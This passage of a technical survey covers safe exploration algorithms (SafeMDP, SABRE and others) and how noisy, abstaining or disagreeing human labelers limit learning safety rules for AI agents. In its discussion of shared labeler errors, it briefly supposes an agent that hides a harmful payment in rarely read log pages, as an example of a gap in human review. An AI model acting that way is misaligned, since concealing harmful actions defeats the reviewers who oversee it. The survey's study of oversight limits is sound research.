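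The table compares the rules, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Rule and method | Main assumptions | Promise | Rate over $T$ rounds | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation, linear model (Safe-LUCB, Safe-LTS, LC-LUCB) | Linear constraint; known safe option; a path of options from it to the optimum | Every round is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Regret $\sqrt T$, or $T^{2/3}$ for Safe-LUCB with zero or unknown slack | Live decisions where one violation can do serious harm |
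| No violation, GP model (SGP-UCB) | Correct kernel; large, varied seed set | Every round is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Regret $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ after exploration, against the best option with slack $\varepsilon$ | Tuning a few settings when many safe ones are already known |
| Limited violation total (DOSLB) | Linear constraints; no seed set | Shortfalls add up slowly, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Violations $\sqrt T$, regret $\log^2 T$ | Limits with a built-in margin, where small excesses do little harm |
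| Limited violation rate (SAFE-BOCP) | Safe fallback; the learner observes each violation | At most a share $\alpha$ of rounds are violations | Up to $\alpha T$ violations; no bound on regret | Frequent decisions whose individual harms are small and reversible |

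## What changes when the learner must act to reach the point it wants to test?

The learners in the previous sections could pick any option, or at least any certified one, and query it at once. To measure the ground at the edge of a crater, a robot first has to drive there, and every spot on the way must be safe. It also needs a safe way back, or it may get stuck after a single measurement. The company's agent has the same difficulty when it can't undo an action, such as closing an account that only the customer can reopen.

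Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action alone. The agent picks one action at a time, following a rule called its policy.

### A way there and a way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this setting with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows where every action leads, but it doesn't know $g$, which now gives each state $x$ a number. If it has measured $g$ to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere in a certified set $S$, it may add a state $x$ that meets three conditions:

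- The state $x$ is close enough to some state in $S$ to pass SafeOpt's Lipschitz test for safety.
- A single action leads from $S$ to $x$.
- A path of any length leads from $x$ back to $S$, through states that all meet the first condition.

Suppose a rover stands on a plateau above a flat ledge. It can drive down safely, but the slope is too steep to climb back up. The ledge therefore meets the first two conditions but fails the third. If a gentle ramp also leads from the ledge back up to the plateau, the rover may drive down, but only after it has certified the whole ramp.

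In each round, SafeMDP applies these conditions with the lower ends of the confidence intervals. It then picks the expander with the widest interval, takes the shortest certified path there and measures $g$. It stops when no expander's interval is wider than $\varepsilon$.

The theorem makes the same assumptions about $g$ as SafeOpt's. It also requires that the agent can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed set $S_0$. A seed set with a single state meets this requirement if the agent can stay in that state. Let $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ be the set of states the agent can add by applying the three conditions repeatedly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent passes through is safe, and after at most $t^*$ measurements the agent has certified all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ and nothing outside $\bar R_0(S_0)$.

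The formula for $t^*$ is the same as SafeOpt's, except that $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ replaces $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$, but it counts only measurements, not the moves between them. A shortest path visits each certified state at most once, so on the earlier 50 by 50 grid, with its bound of about 75 million measurements, the agent might need up to 190 billion moves. Real trips would be much shorter, though Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that always picking the most uncertain state can lead to long ones.

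### The rover and the crater

The researchers tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre terrain model of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could move in four directions and climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. They set the safety limit at 25 degrees, so a move was unsafe if it climbed more than about 0.47 metres. Since safety depended on the move and not just on the square, they treated each move as a separate state.

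Driving downhill always counted as safe, so this limit alone didn't keep the rover out of a crater it could never leave. Only the return condition did. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. The alternatives all did worse:

- Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck.
- Without the safety condition, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.
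- With both conditions but no preference for expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.
- With random moves, it attempted an unsafe move after some exploration.

The test shows why an agent needs both conditions, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. It covers one area, and the researchers had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and reasonable exploration. They also fixed $\beta_t^2$ at 2 instead of using the theorem's value, because they aimed for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run. Under the paper's definition, the interval then extends only 1.4 standard deviations each way, so if $g$ were a random draw from the GP, the true value at a given state would fall below the interval about 8% of the time.

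### Continuous motion and a much smaller bound

A car's state includes its position, heading and speed, and a fine grid over all of these would be enormous. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) uses no grid. The paper assumes the agent knows its equations of motion exactly, but not the constraint, such as where the obstacles are. In each round the agent looks for a point that it can visit on a certified round trip of at most time $T$ and where the interval for $g$ is at least $\varepsilon$ wide. It drives there, takes a measurement and returns. It stops when no such point remains.

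The query bound follows from the same information-gain argument as LSE's. Since the interval's width $w_i$ is at least $\varepsilon$ at each of the $n$ measurements,

$$n\,\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n.$$

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound. With the settings of the grid example, including $\beta = 3$, the bound is about 30,000 measurements instead of 75 million. The paper's formula for the multiplier gives $\beta \approx 5.7$ if the RKHS norm is at most 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, which raises the bound to about 110,000. A round lasts at most $T + T_c$, where $T_c$ is the time needed to reach the start of the trip. If $T + T_c$ is 30 seconds, exploration ends within about 38 days.

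The argument works for any rule that measures only where the interval is at least $\varepsilon$ wide. SafeMDP's rule does this, so the number of states in its bound seems to come from how the proof counts expansions, not from what the algorithm does.

When the agent stops, it has certified every point it could reach and return from while keeping $g$ at least $\varepsilon$ above the threshold. This part of the theorem assumes that the agent can approach the edge of the certified area and turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the counterexample of a pendulum that can swing in only one direction. By the time the pendulum is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can't avoid a collision. Cars and drones meet the condition, but a software agent that sends emails or makes payments often can't turn back.

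### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, studied the reverse problem, in which the agent knows the constraint but not how it will move. This is harder because the agent can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure. It chooses a plan that is safe under every model of its motion that fits the data, and that leads to a state where the prediction is uncertain under at least one of those models. If the agent reaches that state, it gets the measurement it wanted, and if it drifts far off course, it learns that the model was wrong somewhere along the way.

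With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent stays safe throughout and finishes exploring after a bounded number of rounds, each with a fixed number of steps. For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Noise limits the accuracy the agent can achieve. *ActSafe* (2024) had already proved safety and a bound on sample complexity for continuous states and actions, but it relies on resetting the system between attempts. The 2025 method needs no resets, which matters for a drone in flight.

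Checking a plan against every possible model is impossible in practice, so implementations check it against a finite number of models drawn from the GP. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how many draws are needed for at least one to be close to the truth with high probability. The bound can be large, but far fewer draws were enough in the paper's experiments.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how much an agent can ever explore safely when it doesn't know how its actions will change its state. They represent its knowledge as an uncertain model, which lists every next state that is still possible for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state meets the constraint and every possible next state also appears in the zone. An agent that starts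 inside can therefore stay inside forever.

A more precise model allows a larger feasible zone, and a larger zone provides more data to refine the model. The researchers' method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and refining the model. To refine it, SEE collects data throughout the zone and uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out next states elsewhere. The researchers prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends at an equilibrium where neither can improve.

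This equilibrium can be far smaller than the zone that an agent with a perfect model could use. In three simulated tasks, SEE had no violations and recovered 100% of that ideal zone after 8 iterations, 52.05% after 14 and 95.78% after 10. In the first task, the true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. SEE still recovered the whole zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only 1.08% with an estimate of 2.00. The drop is probably so sudden because the states in this task have whole-number coordinates. With an estimate of 2.00, the same action taken from two neighbouring states could lead to states two squares apart, which an estimate of 1.90 rules out. SEE also recovered only 0.44% when the researchers reduced the small region in which the agent knew its motion exactly at the start.

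Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of the constant and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. As with SafeOpt's multiplier, though, a violation may be the only sign that the value is wrong. SEE also gives no bound on the number of measurements, and it assumes the agent can start from any state, so the agent doesn't have to travel to the places it tests.

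### When actions go wrong at random

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that each action has the intended effect. A rover on sand may slip sideways, and a route along the edge of a crater is then dangerous even if every square on it is safe. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, adapt the conditions of SafeMDP to random transitions with known probabilities. The order of the steps is important:

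1. The GP and a Lipschitz constant identify states that are safe in themselves.
2. The algorithm keeps only those from which the agent can get back to the certified set. Some action must have a chance of bringing it closer and no chance of taking it outside the set of states kept. The algorithm repeats this check until no more states drop out, so the agent always has a way back wherever it slips.
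3. The agent may head for a new state only if every place it might land instead has also passed the second step.

The return trip can take any number of steps, but the agent completes it with probability 1.

In 80 trials on eight simulated maps, each move went in the intended direction 35% of the time and otherwise slipped to one of two diagonals. The new method reached the goal every time without violating the constraint. A version of GoOSE that ignored the randomness reached the goal in 35% of trials and violated the constraint in 65%. With zero violations in 80 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the new method's true violation rate is about 3.7%.

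For continuous states, Shinde and colleagues dropped the guarantee that the learner could return because tracking the sets became too difficult. In 425 runs, their method reached the goal 70.35% of the time and violated the constraint 6.82% of the time, compared with 41.8% and 49.8% for the baseline. In the remaining 23% of runs, it did neither. They attribute the violations and failures mainly to poor GP settings. A variant that narrowed its confidence intervals whenever it got stuck reached the goal in 88.47% of runs but violated the constraint in 9.88%.

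They applied the same idea to a simulated robot arm that had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far, and modeled uncertainty about the physics as random noise. With a noise variance of 0.000175, the arm reached the goal in 81.8% of 55 trials and had violations in 3.64%. With a variance of 0.0002, it had no violations, but its success rate fell to 76.36%. The paper gives no bound on the number of measurements for any of these versions.

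### Learning from yes/no answers

All these methods need numerical measurements or observed movements. People more naturally say whether an action is acceptable, but a yes or no gives much less information because it doesn't show how far the action is from the cut-off. If a person approves a refund limit of 0.30, the cut-off could still be 0.31.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves a bound on the number of such labels. The agent works in episodes of $N$ steps and chooses among $K$ actions at each step. Between episodes, it can ask a labeler whether a given action would be safe in a state it has already seen. Only the actions it takes have to be safe, so it can ask about actions it would never take and learn which ones are unsafe without causing harm.

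The agent starts with a class of candidate safety rules. The rules that agree with all labels so far form the version space. The region of disagreement contains the states where two of these rules differ on whether some action is safe. Suppose the candidates are all possible refund cut-offs, and the labeler has approved 0.30 and rejected 0.60. Cut-offs between these values remain possible, so the rules disagree about limits in that range. The agent uses only policies whose every action is safe under all remaining rules. If the true rule is among them, the agent can't take an unsafe action, and this guarantee holds with no failure probability $\delta$.

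The reward lost to this caution depends on $U$, the highest probability that any truly safe policy meets the region of disagreement during an episode. If rewards are at most 1 per step and episodes have $N$ steps, restricting the agent to certified policies lowers its expected reward by at most $N U$ per episode. With ten steps and a $U$ of 1%, the agent loses at most 0.1.

Bennett and colleagues point out two problems with running an ordinary learning algorithm and, whenever the agent is unsure, switching to a known safe policy and asking for a label. First, the agent does not seek out states that would reduce $U$, so there is no guarantee on how fast $U$ shrinks. Second, there is no bound on the number of labels, because the standard bounds assume that states always come from the same distribution, and here the distribution changes with the agent's policy. For example, a cleaning robot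 may need few more labels in the living room and then start visiting the kitchen, where it needs many.

Their algorithm, SABRE, looks for disagreement on purpose. It works in $N$ epochs, and within each epoch the set of permitted policies stays fixed. SABRE repeats two steps:

1. It replaces the real reward with a reward for visiting the region of disagreement, and trains a permitted policy to maximise it.
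2. It runs that policy for a batch of episodes and asks for labels on all the disputed actions in the states it visited.

The policy is fixed during each batch, so the standard theory applies, and each batch roughly halves the chance that this policy meets a disputed state. After the first epoch, the agent has learned enough about the first step of any safe policy. After the second, it has learned enough about the first two steps, and so on. Finally, SABRE trains on the real reward, using only permitted policies.

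With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. The number of labels, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, is at most of the order of

$$K N^2\, d_\Pi\, \kappa^2\, d_{\mathrm{VC}}\, \log(1/\varepsilon)\,\log(1/\delta),$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here $d_\Pi$ is the number of policies needed to cover everything that safe policies can visit, and $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, the VC dimension, measures how rich the class of rules is. The disagreement coefficient $\kappa$ limits how large the region of disagreement can be when the remaining rules are nearly right. For a cut-off on a line with evenly spread states, rules that are wrong on at most 1% of states can disagree on at most 2%, so $\kappa$ is 2.

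The number of labels grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as in bisection, while the number of episodes grows at least like $N^4/\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the label bound but multiplies the episodes by at least 100. This tradeoff suits problems where a person's time is scarce and episodes are easy to run.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated problem with five steps, four actions and 21 underlying states. One path gave high rewards, and another gave low rewards but let the agent learn the safety rule faster. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended with a nearly optimal policy. A standard algorithm without safety rules also performed well by the end but took many unsafe actions while learning. SABRE requested labels for 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, or between 70 and 280 labels,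 depending on whether the count includes actions it didn't take.

The experiment was a proof of concept, with labels computed from the true rule and a problem designed to reward learning about safety first. The theory's bound on the number of episodes is too large to be of much practical use here. It is about $4 \times 10^{20}$ for a learning algorithm that has the required guarantee, before including the factors for accuracy and the class of rules. The experiment instead used a popular algorithm without that guarantee.

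### What a human labeler would break

SABRE assumes that every label is correct. Suppose the true cut-off for refunds is 0.40, but the labeler approves 0.50 by mistake. The agent discards every cut-off below 0.50, including the true one, and treats everything up to 0.50 as safe. It never discovers the error, because it asks only about cases where the remaining cut-offs disagree, and they all classify 0.45 as safe. A labeler who makes a mistake on 1% of questions has a 6% chance of answering 280 questions in a row correctly.

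People could also break the assumption that the class contains the true rule. A cleaning robot's owner may object to it driving over one cable but not another, for reasons the camera image doesn't show. Two members of a household may follow different rules, and then no single rule fits both sets of answers. Bennett and colleagues call the need for a correct class a major limitation because the safety guarantee depends on it.

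The known safe policy doesn't depend on the labeler's accuracy. It replaces SafeMDP's return condition by ensuring that the agent always has a safe action available. For a cleaning robot, the policy can be to stay still, and in other applications the agent could end the episode or hand control to an expert. But the policy has to be safe in every state the agent might reach, so stopping doesn't qualify for a car that might be in the middle of a motorway.

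## What happens when the answers come from people?

Most of the methods so far direct their queries towards the boundary, where people find options hardest to judge. Lang and Baum ran into this problem in 1992, when they used an algorithm that composed its own questions to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the algorithm typically asked about a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People answered very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

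A learner that picks its queries from real transcripts avoids meaningless queries, but it still picks borderline cases. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set for safety filters, ten people judged each of 1,040 sampled items against a written rule. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time on plain requests, but only 72.6% on responses written to fall near the rule's limit. Language models had produced the labels, so a mismatch doesn't prove the person was wrong. In *IndicSafe* (2026), agreement between people and a language-model judge was also lower on ambiguous prompts (0.56) than on harmful instructions (0.71), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

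### Three kinds of error

Let $g(x)$ again be the probability that a labeler approves option $x$, with $h = 1/2$, and let $p$ be the probability that a single answer about $x$ is wrong. The gap is then $1/2 - p$. How much wrong answers matter depends on how $p$ behaves:

- With fixed error, $p$ stays below some constant under one half, such as 10%, however close the option is to the boundary. The literature calls this bounded noise.
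- With boundary error, $p$ rises to one half as the option approaches the boundary.
- With shared error, all labelers give the same wrong answer, so the approval share itself is on the wrong side of one half.

If labelers err independently, the company can ask several of them and take the majority. The chance that the majority of $n$ is wrong is at most $e^{-2n(1/2-p)^2}$, so a failure probability of $\delta$ takes

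$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,(1/2-p)^2}$$

answers. For $\delta = 1\%$, that is about 15 answers when $p$ is 10%, 230 when it is 40% and 23,000 when it is 49%. The formula is cautious. An exact calculation gives 5 answers for the easy case, and a normal approximation gives about 130 and 13,500 for the others, but the steep rise near one half remains.

Majority voting does not reduce errors that all labelers share. Suppose that in 3% of its runs, an agent hides a harmful payment on a page of the log that nobody opens. The majority gets those runs wrong whether the company hires ten labelers or 23,000. Partly shared errors also limit how much voting helps. If the errors of any two labelers have a correlation of 0.05, an unlimited number of votes is only about as informative as 20 independent ones.

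Angluin and colleagues distinguish errors that persist when the learner repeats a question from errors that don't. Repetition helps only with the second kind. Their method for persistent errors assumes a limit on their number, and that the learner can propose a complete rule and receive a correct counterexample if the rule is wrong. A company would need something comparable, such as thorough investigations of real incidents, to discover what its labelers consistently miss.

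### What choosing the questions still gains

When the error rate is fixed, a learner can adapt bisection instead of repeating every query many times. It keeps a probability distribution over possible cut-offs and queries the median. Suppose answers are wrong at most 10% of the time and a labeler approves a refund limit of 0.50. Plain bisection would rule out every cut-off below 0.50 and query 0.75 next. The probabilistic version would query about 0.72, because it still gives those lower cut-offs a combined probability of 10%. If the answer at 0.50 was wrong, later answers can still correct it.

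Castro and Nowak analyse a version of this method by Burnashev and Zigangirov. After $n$ answers, its average error is at most $\sqrt2\,e^{-n\,\text{gap}^2/2}$, where the gap is the smallest difference between the labelers' error rate and 1/2 at any query point. This bound falls below 0.01 after 62 answers if labelers err at most 10% of the time, and after about 990 if they err up to 40% of the time. For a fixed gap, the number of answers needed to reach an average error of $\varepsilon$ still grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as in bisection without noise.

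Boundary error changes this. Castro and Nowak describe it with a number $\kappa$, assuming that the gap at distance $r$ from the boundary is roughly proportional to $r^{\kappa-1}$. If $\kappa = 1$, approval jumps across 50%, which is the case of fixed error. If $\kappa = 2$, approval passes through 50% at a steady rate, as in the earlier example of labelers split 51 to 49. Castro and Nowak consider this case the most likely in practice, because small errors in measuring the features would smooth out a jump. If $\kappa$ is larger, approval is almost flat around 50%.

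They measure accuracy by excess error, which weights each misclassified option by the margin of the vote on it. A misclassified option that 90% of labelers reject has weight 0.8, while one that 51% reject has weight 0.02. The table gives the number of labels needed, up to constant factors, to reach an excess error of 0.01 when the options lie on a line.

| How approval crosses 50% | $\kappa$ | Labels the learner chooses | Labels at random |
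|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Steadily | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Slowly | 3 | 460 | 2,200 |
| Almost flat | 10 | 4,000 | 6,300 |

In $d$ dimensions the answer also depends on how smooth the boundary is. Let $s$ be its smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. The best possible numbers of labels, up to constants and logarithms, are

$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{\frac{2\kappa-2+(d-1)/s}{\kappa}}\ \text{if the learner chooses them,}\qquad \left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{\frac{2\kappa-1+(d-1)/s}{\kappa}}\ \text{if it doesn't.}$$

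A learner that chooses its labels needs fewer of them by a factor of $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/\kappa}$, whatever the dimension and smoothness. For an excess error of 0.01, that factor is 100 if people's error rate is fixed ($\kappa = 1$), 10 if approval changes steadily across the boundary ($\kappa = 2$) and 1.6 if $\kappa = 10$. The exception is a line with $\kappa = 1$, where the learner still needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, so the saving is smaller (a factor of 20 in the table). A smoother boundary can reduce the number of labels far more. With ten dimensions, $\kappa = 2$ and the same excess error, a learner that chooses its labels needs on the order of $10^{11}$ if $s = 1$ and $10^5$ if $s = 3$.

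The same boundary took $10^{18}$ labels in the earlier example, where the answers were much more reliable. The figure here is only $10^{11}$ because excess error gives very little weight to mistakes on options where labelers are almost evenly split. When approval crosses 50% steadily, a slightly misplaced boundary affects only those options. Placing the boundary to within 0.01 would take on the order of $10^{22}$ labels. A company should be wary of a guarantee in terms of excess error, because accepting a seriously dangerous option adds almost nothing to that error if half the labelers fail to notice the danger.

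Castro and Nowak's method also requires knowing $\kappa$ in advance, which a company wouldn't. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) shows that whether choosing the labels helps can depend on a detail of the noise assumption. If labelers may be split exactly evenly over a whole region, and the options are spread fairly uniformly, no active learner can beat the rate of random sampling by more than a constant factor. The learner can't tell exact ties from tiny majorities, so it may waste labels on the ties. When the options are very unevenly spread, active learning can again beat the worst case for random sampling, because random samples may miss parts of the boundary. This may be the usual case for an agent whose borderline actions are rare in its logs.

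### Flat boundaries

A flat boundary, or linear separator, is much easier to learn because about $d$ numbers describe it. According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), Balcan, Broder and Zhang proved that active learning improves the rate for linear separators in several dimensions, much as it does for cut-offs on a line. The strongest results are for fixed error. Suppose the options are spread evenly over a sphere, the boundary passes through its centre, and each answer is wrong with probability at most $p$. Yan and Zhang proved in 2017 that the number of labels then needs to be only on the order of

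$$\frac{d}{(1-2p)^2}\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon,$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors. Random labels would take on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ even if every answer were correct.

A counting argument shows that little improvement on this is possible. Roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ flat boundaries through the centre differ from one another by more than $\varepsilon$, and each correct yes or no rules out at best half of them. With ten dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learner therefore needs around 60 correct answers, ignoring constants. If answers are wrong 10% of the time, each carries at most 0.53 bits of information, and the minimum rises to about 110 answers. If they are wrong 40% of the time, each carries at most 0.03 bits, and the minimum rises to about 2,100.

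The even spread is essential. If the options lie on a circle and a straight line can cut off any small arc, finding an arc that contains 1% of the options takes about a hundred queries, as finding the narrow band did in the first example.

The number of labels also stops growing logarithmically if no flat boundary fits all the answers. If even the best flat boundary disagrees with a share $\nu$ of them, in an arbitrary pattern, a learner needs at least on the order of $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels (Kääriäinen, 2006). With $\nu = 10\%$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this minimum from roughly 100 to 10,000. Bisection would need only three or four more queries for the same improvement.

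### Letting people say they are unsure

A labeler who can answer only yes or no has to guess when unsure. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study what a learner gains if the labeler may also abstain. If people abstain more often near the boundary, their abstentions show where it is.

Their algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the cut-off and repeatedly queries three points in it, at one quarter, one half and three quarters of its length. It stops querying them once either of two tests gives a significant result:

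- The yes/no test checks whether most answers at an outer point are yes or no, which shows on which side of that point the cut-off lies.
- The abstention test checks whether the labeler answers more often at an outer point than at the middle one. If so, the cut-off can't lie beyond the outer point, because that point would then be closer to it than the middle is.

Either result removes a quarter of the interval. Suppose the cut-off for refunds is 0.40 and the chance of getting an answer equals the distance from it. The labeler then answers 15% of the time at 0.25, 10% at 0.50 and 35% at 0.75. Once the learner has made enough queries to be sure that the labeler answers more often at 0.75 than at 0.50, it discards everything above 0.75, even if it has ignored the answers themselves. Locating the cut-off to within 0.01 takes 14 such rounds.

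Suppose the labeler never becomes less likely to abstain as queries approach the cut-off, and its answers are wrong at most half the time. Then the final estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the cut-off with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, provided the algorithm stops. Yan and colleagues need stronger assumptions about the labeler to bound the number of queries. Let $f(r)$ be the probability that the labeler answers rather than abstains at distance $r$ from the cut-off.

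If the labeler answers at least that often, and the answers have boundary error with parameter $\kappa$, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{1}{f(\varepsilon/2)}\;\varepsilon^{-2(\kappa-1)}$$

queries, up to logarithms. If $f$ gives the exact chance of an answer and isn't too flat near the cut-off, the second factor disappears and $1/f(\varepsilon/2)$ queries are enough, even if the answers are close to coin flips. More precisely, $f$ must fall by at least some fixed proportion whenever the distance shrinks by a third. With $f(r) = r$, $\kappa = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first bound is on the order of a million queries and the second on the order of a few hundred.

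The saving is so large because answers near the cut-off are rare. Distinguishing a labeler who answers 1% of the time from one who answers 2% of the time takes on the order of 1/0.01 queries, or hundreds to a couple of thousand with realistic constants. Distinguishing 50% approval from 51% takes on the order of $1/0.01^2$. Yan and colleagues compare two equally uncertain labelers in the same way. One guesses when unsure, which can mislead the learner, and the other avoids this by abstaining. If their uncertainty fades in proportion to the distance from the cut-off, the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries with the guesser and $1/\varepsilon$ with the abstainer.

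Unlike Castro and Nowak's method, the algorithm needs no information about $f$ or $\kappa$, and lower bounds show that it is nearly optimal under some technical conditions. In $d$ dimensions, it runs a separate search along each line of a grid and interpolates between the results, which multiplies both bounds by about $d\,\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/s}$. Abstentions can therefore remove the need for extra queries to handle noisy answers, but not the need for more queries to trace a surface. With ten dimensions, $s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor is $10^{19}$.

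People may also abstain for reasons unrelated to the boundary. A labeler might skip a log because it is long or in a language they read poorly. If abstention is equally common across a range that includes the cut-off, it doesn't help locate the cut-off within that range, and the learner has to rely on the noisy answers. It is worse if abstention peaks in the wrong place. Suppose the company's policy limits refunds to 0.30, but labelers misremember it and are most unsure at 0.45. The algorithm will then settle on 0.45, and its stated confidence will be false because its first assumption doesn't hold.

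It also assumes that asking again gives a fresh response. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, assume instead that a labeler who abstains once on an item will always abstain on it. Abstentions count against the learner's fixed budget, and the learner estimates the labeler's abstention rate along with the classification rule. When both labels are equally likely, one of their two selection rules prefers items with about a one-in-three chance of abstention, because the response then also gives information about the labeler. Their theorem guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable value of an information measure, averaged over the learner's prior beliefs, but it doesn't give the number of labels needed for accurate classification.

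After learning, the company has to decide what to do with the options nobody could judge. A cautious company would treat them as unsafe, because it matters how an agent's options are labeled. One version of Angluin and colleagues' theory lets the learner classify such cases either way, on the grounds that the right label for a blurred digit that could be a 5 or a 7 doesn't matter.

### What comparisons can't reveal

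Instead of asking whether one behaviour is acceptable, the company could ask which of two is better. Developers of language models often collect such comparisons anyway. In the usual model, a labeler prefers $x$ to $x'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g(x)-g(x'))}},$$

where $g$ is now a score and not an approval share. If two behaviours score 0.2 and −0.1, labelers prefer the better one 57% of the time. They would do exactly the same if the scores were 5.2 and 4.9. Adding a constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons alone can't show whether both options are safe, both are unsafe or the threshold lies between them.

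*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds for both kinds of question under a linear model. Each query shows a person a list of options to either score or rank. The learner fixes its plan in advance, much as in the designs of Mason and colleagues, and with ten features it never needs more than 55 different lists. When people give scores, the largest total squared error on any list is at most on the order of $(d^2 + d\log(1/\delta))/n$ after $n$ queries, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The results for rankings are similar. But the aim in both cases is to put the options in the right order, which doesn't require a threshold.

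If 1,000 options are already sorted correctly from worst to best, bisection can find the threshold with about ten correct yes/no labels. Sorting them from scratch takes around 8,500 comparisons even if every answer is correct, whereas labelling each option directly takes 1,000 labels. Comparisons therefore save work only if the company already has them, if people answer them much more reliably than they label options, or if a model can generalise from a few comparisons to many options.

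The company could also ask whether each behaviour is better or worse than a reference case that it considers only just acceptable. This fixes the threshold, but someone first has to choose the reference. The boundary error also returns, because a behaviour close to the threshold is about as good as the reference.

### How people label AI outputs

Datasets with many labels per item can be used to check the three noise models. An early example, DICES (2023), contains conversations with chatbots. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that DICES has 123 ratings per item and an agreement score of only 0.24, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

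Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found the same score for images in *Whose View of Safety?* They recruited 637 people, in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 prompts, each paired with a generated image. Each pair received about 32 ratings on a five-point scale of harm, and raters could also answer "unsure". The researchers chose pairs on which earlier raters were split, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

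In a simple model where half the items are unsafe and every labeler errs independently at the same rate $p$, the agreement score is $(1-2p)^2$. A score of 0.24 then corresponds to an error rate of about 26%. At that rate, a majority vote with a 1% failure probability takes about 39 answers per item, which is manageable for a few hundred items but expensive for thousands of long agent logs.

But the model is too optimistic, because error rates differ between items. The drop from 88.1% to 72.6% in *BabelSafe* is evidence against one constant rate and fits boundary error better. If every answer on the borderline responses had an independent 27.4% chance of being wrong, a majority of the ten labelers would have matched the dataset's label on 89% of those responses. The majority actually matched on 82.7%, so some responses must have had much higher error rates than others.

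This result doesn't show whether the errors are boundary errors or shared errors. If labelers are nearly evenly split on the hard responses, more votes would eventually settle them correctly. If most labelers misread those responses, or the language models labeled them wrongly, more votes wouldn't remove the mismatch. The company could test this by collecting 50 or 100 answers on a sample of hard cases and checking them against a careful investigation. If accuracy stops rising as votes are added, the remaining error is shared.

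Rastogi and colleagues found evidence of systematic differences between groups of raters. Women gave a higher harm score than men with probability 0.55, and Black raters gave a higher score than White raters with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The gap between the oldest and youngest raters was tiny. Some groups defined by several traits at once were more distinct. Young Black raters, for example, agreed with one another about 39% more than with everyone else.

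These differences are modest on average but can reverse individual verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety evaluation by drawing five ratings from one group and five from all other raters. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category were likely to be rated unsafe by the group but safe by the other raters. Hiring more raters from the same pool would make either verdict look more certain.

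Rastogi and colleagues also had verdicts from five people trained in safety guidelines. The majority of those five often called an image safe when the most common rating in the diverse pool counted it as harmful, especially in the bias category. The researchers had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they couldn't tell whether the training or the raters' backgrounds caused the difference.

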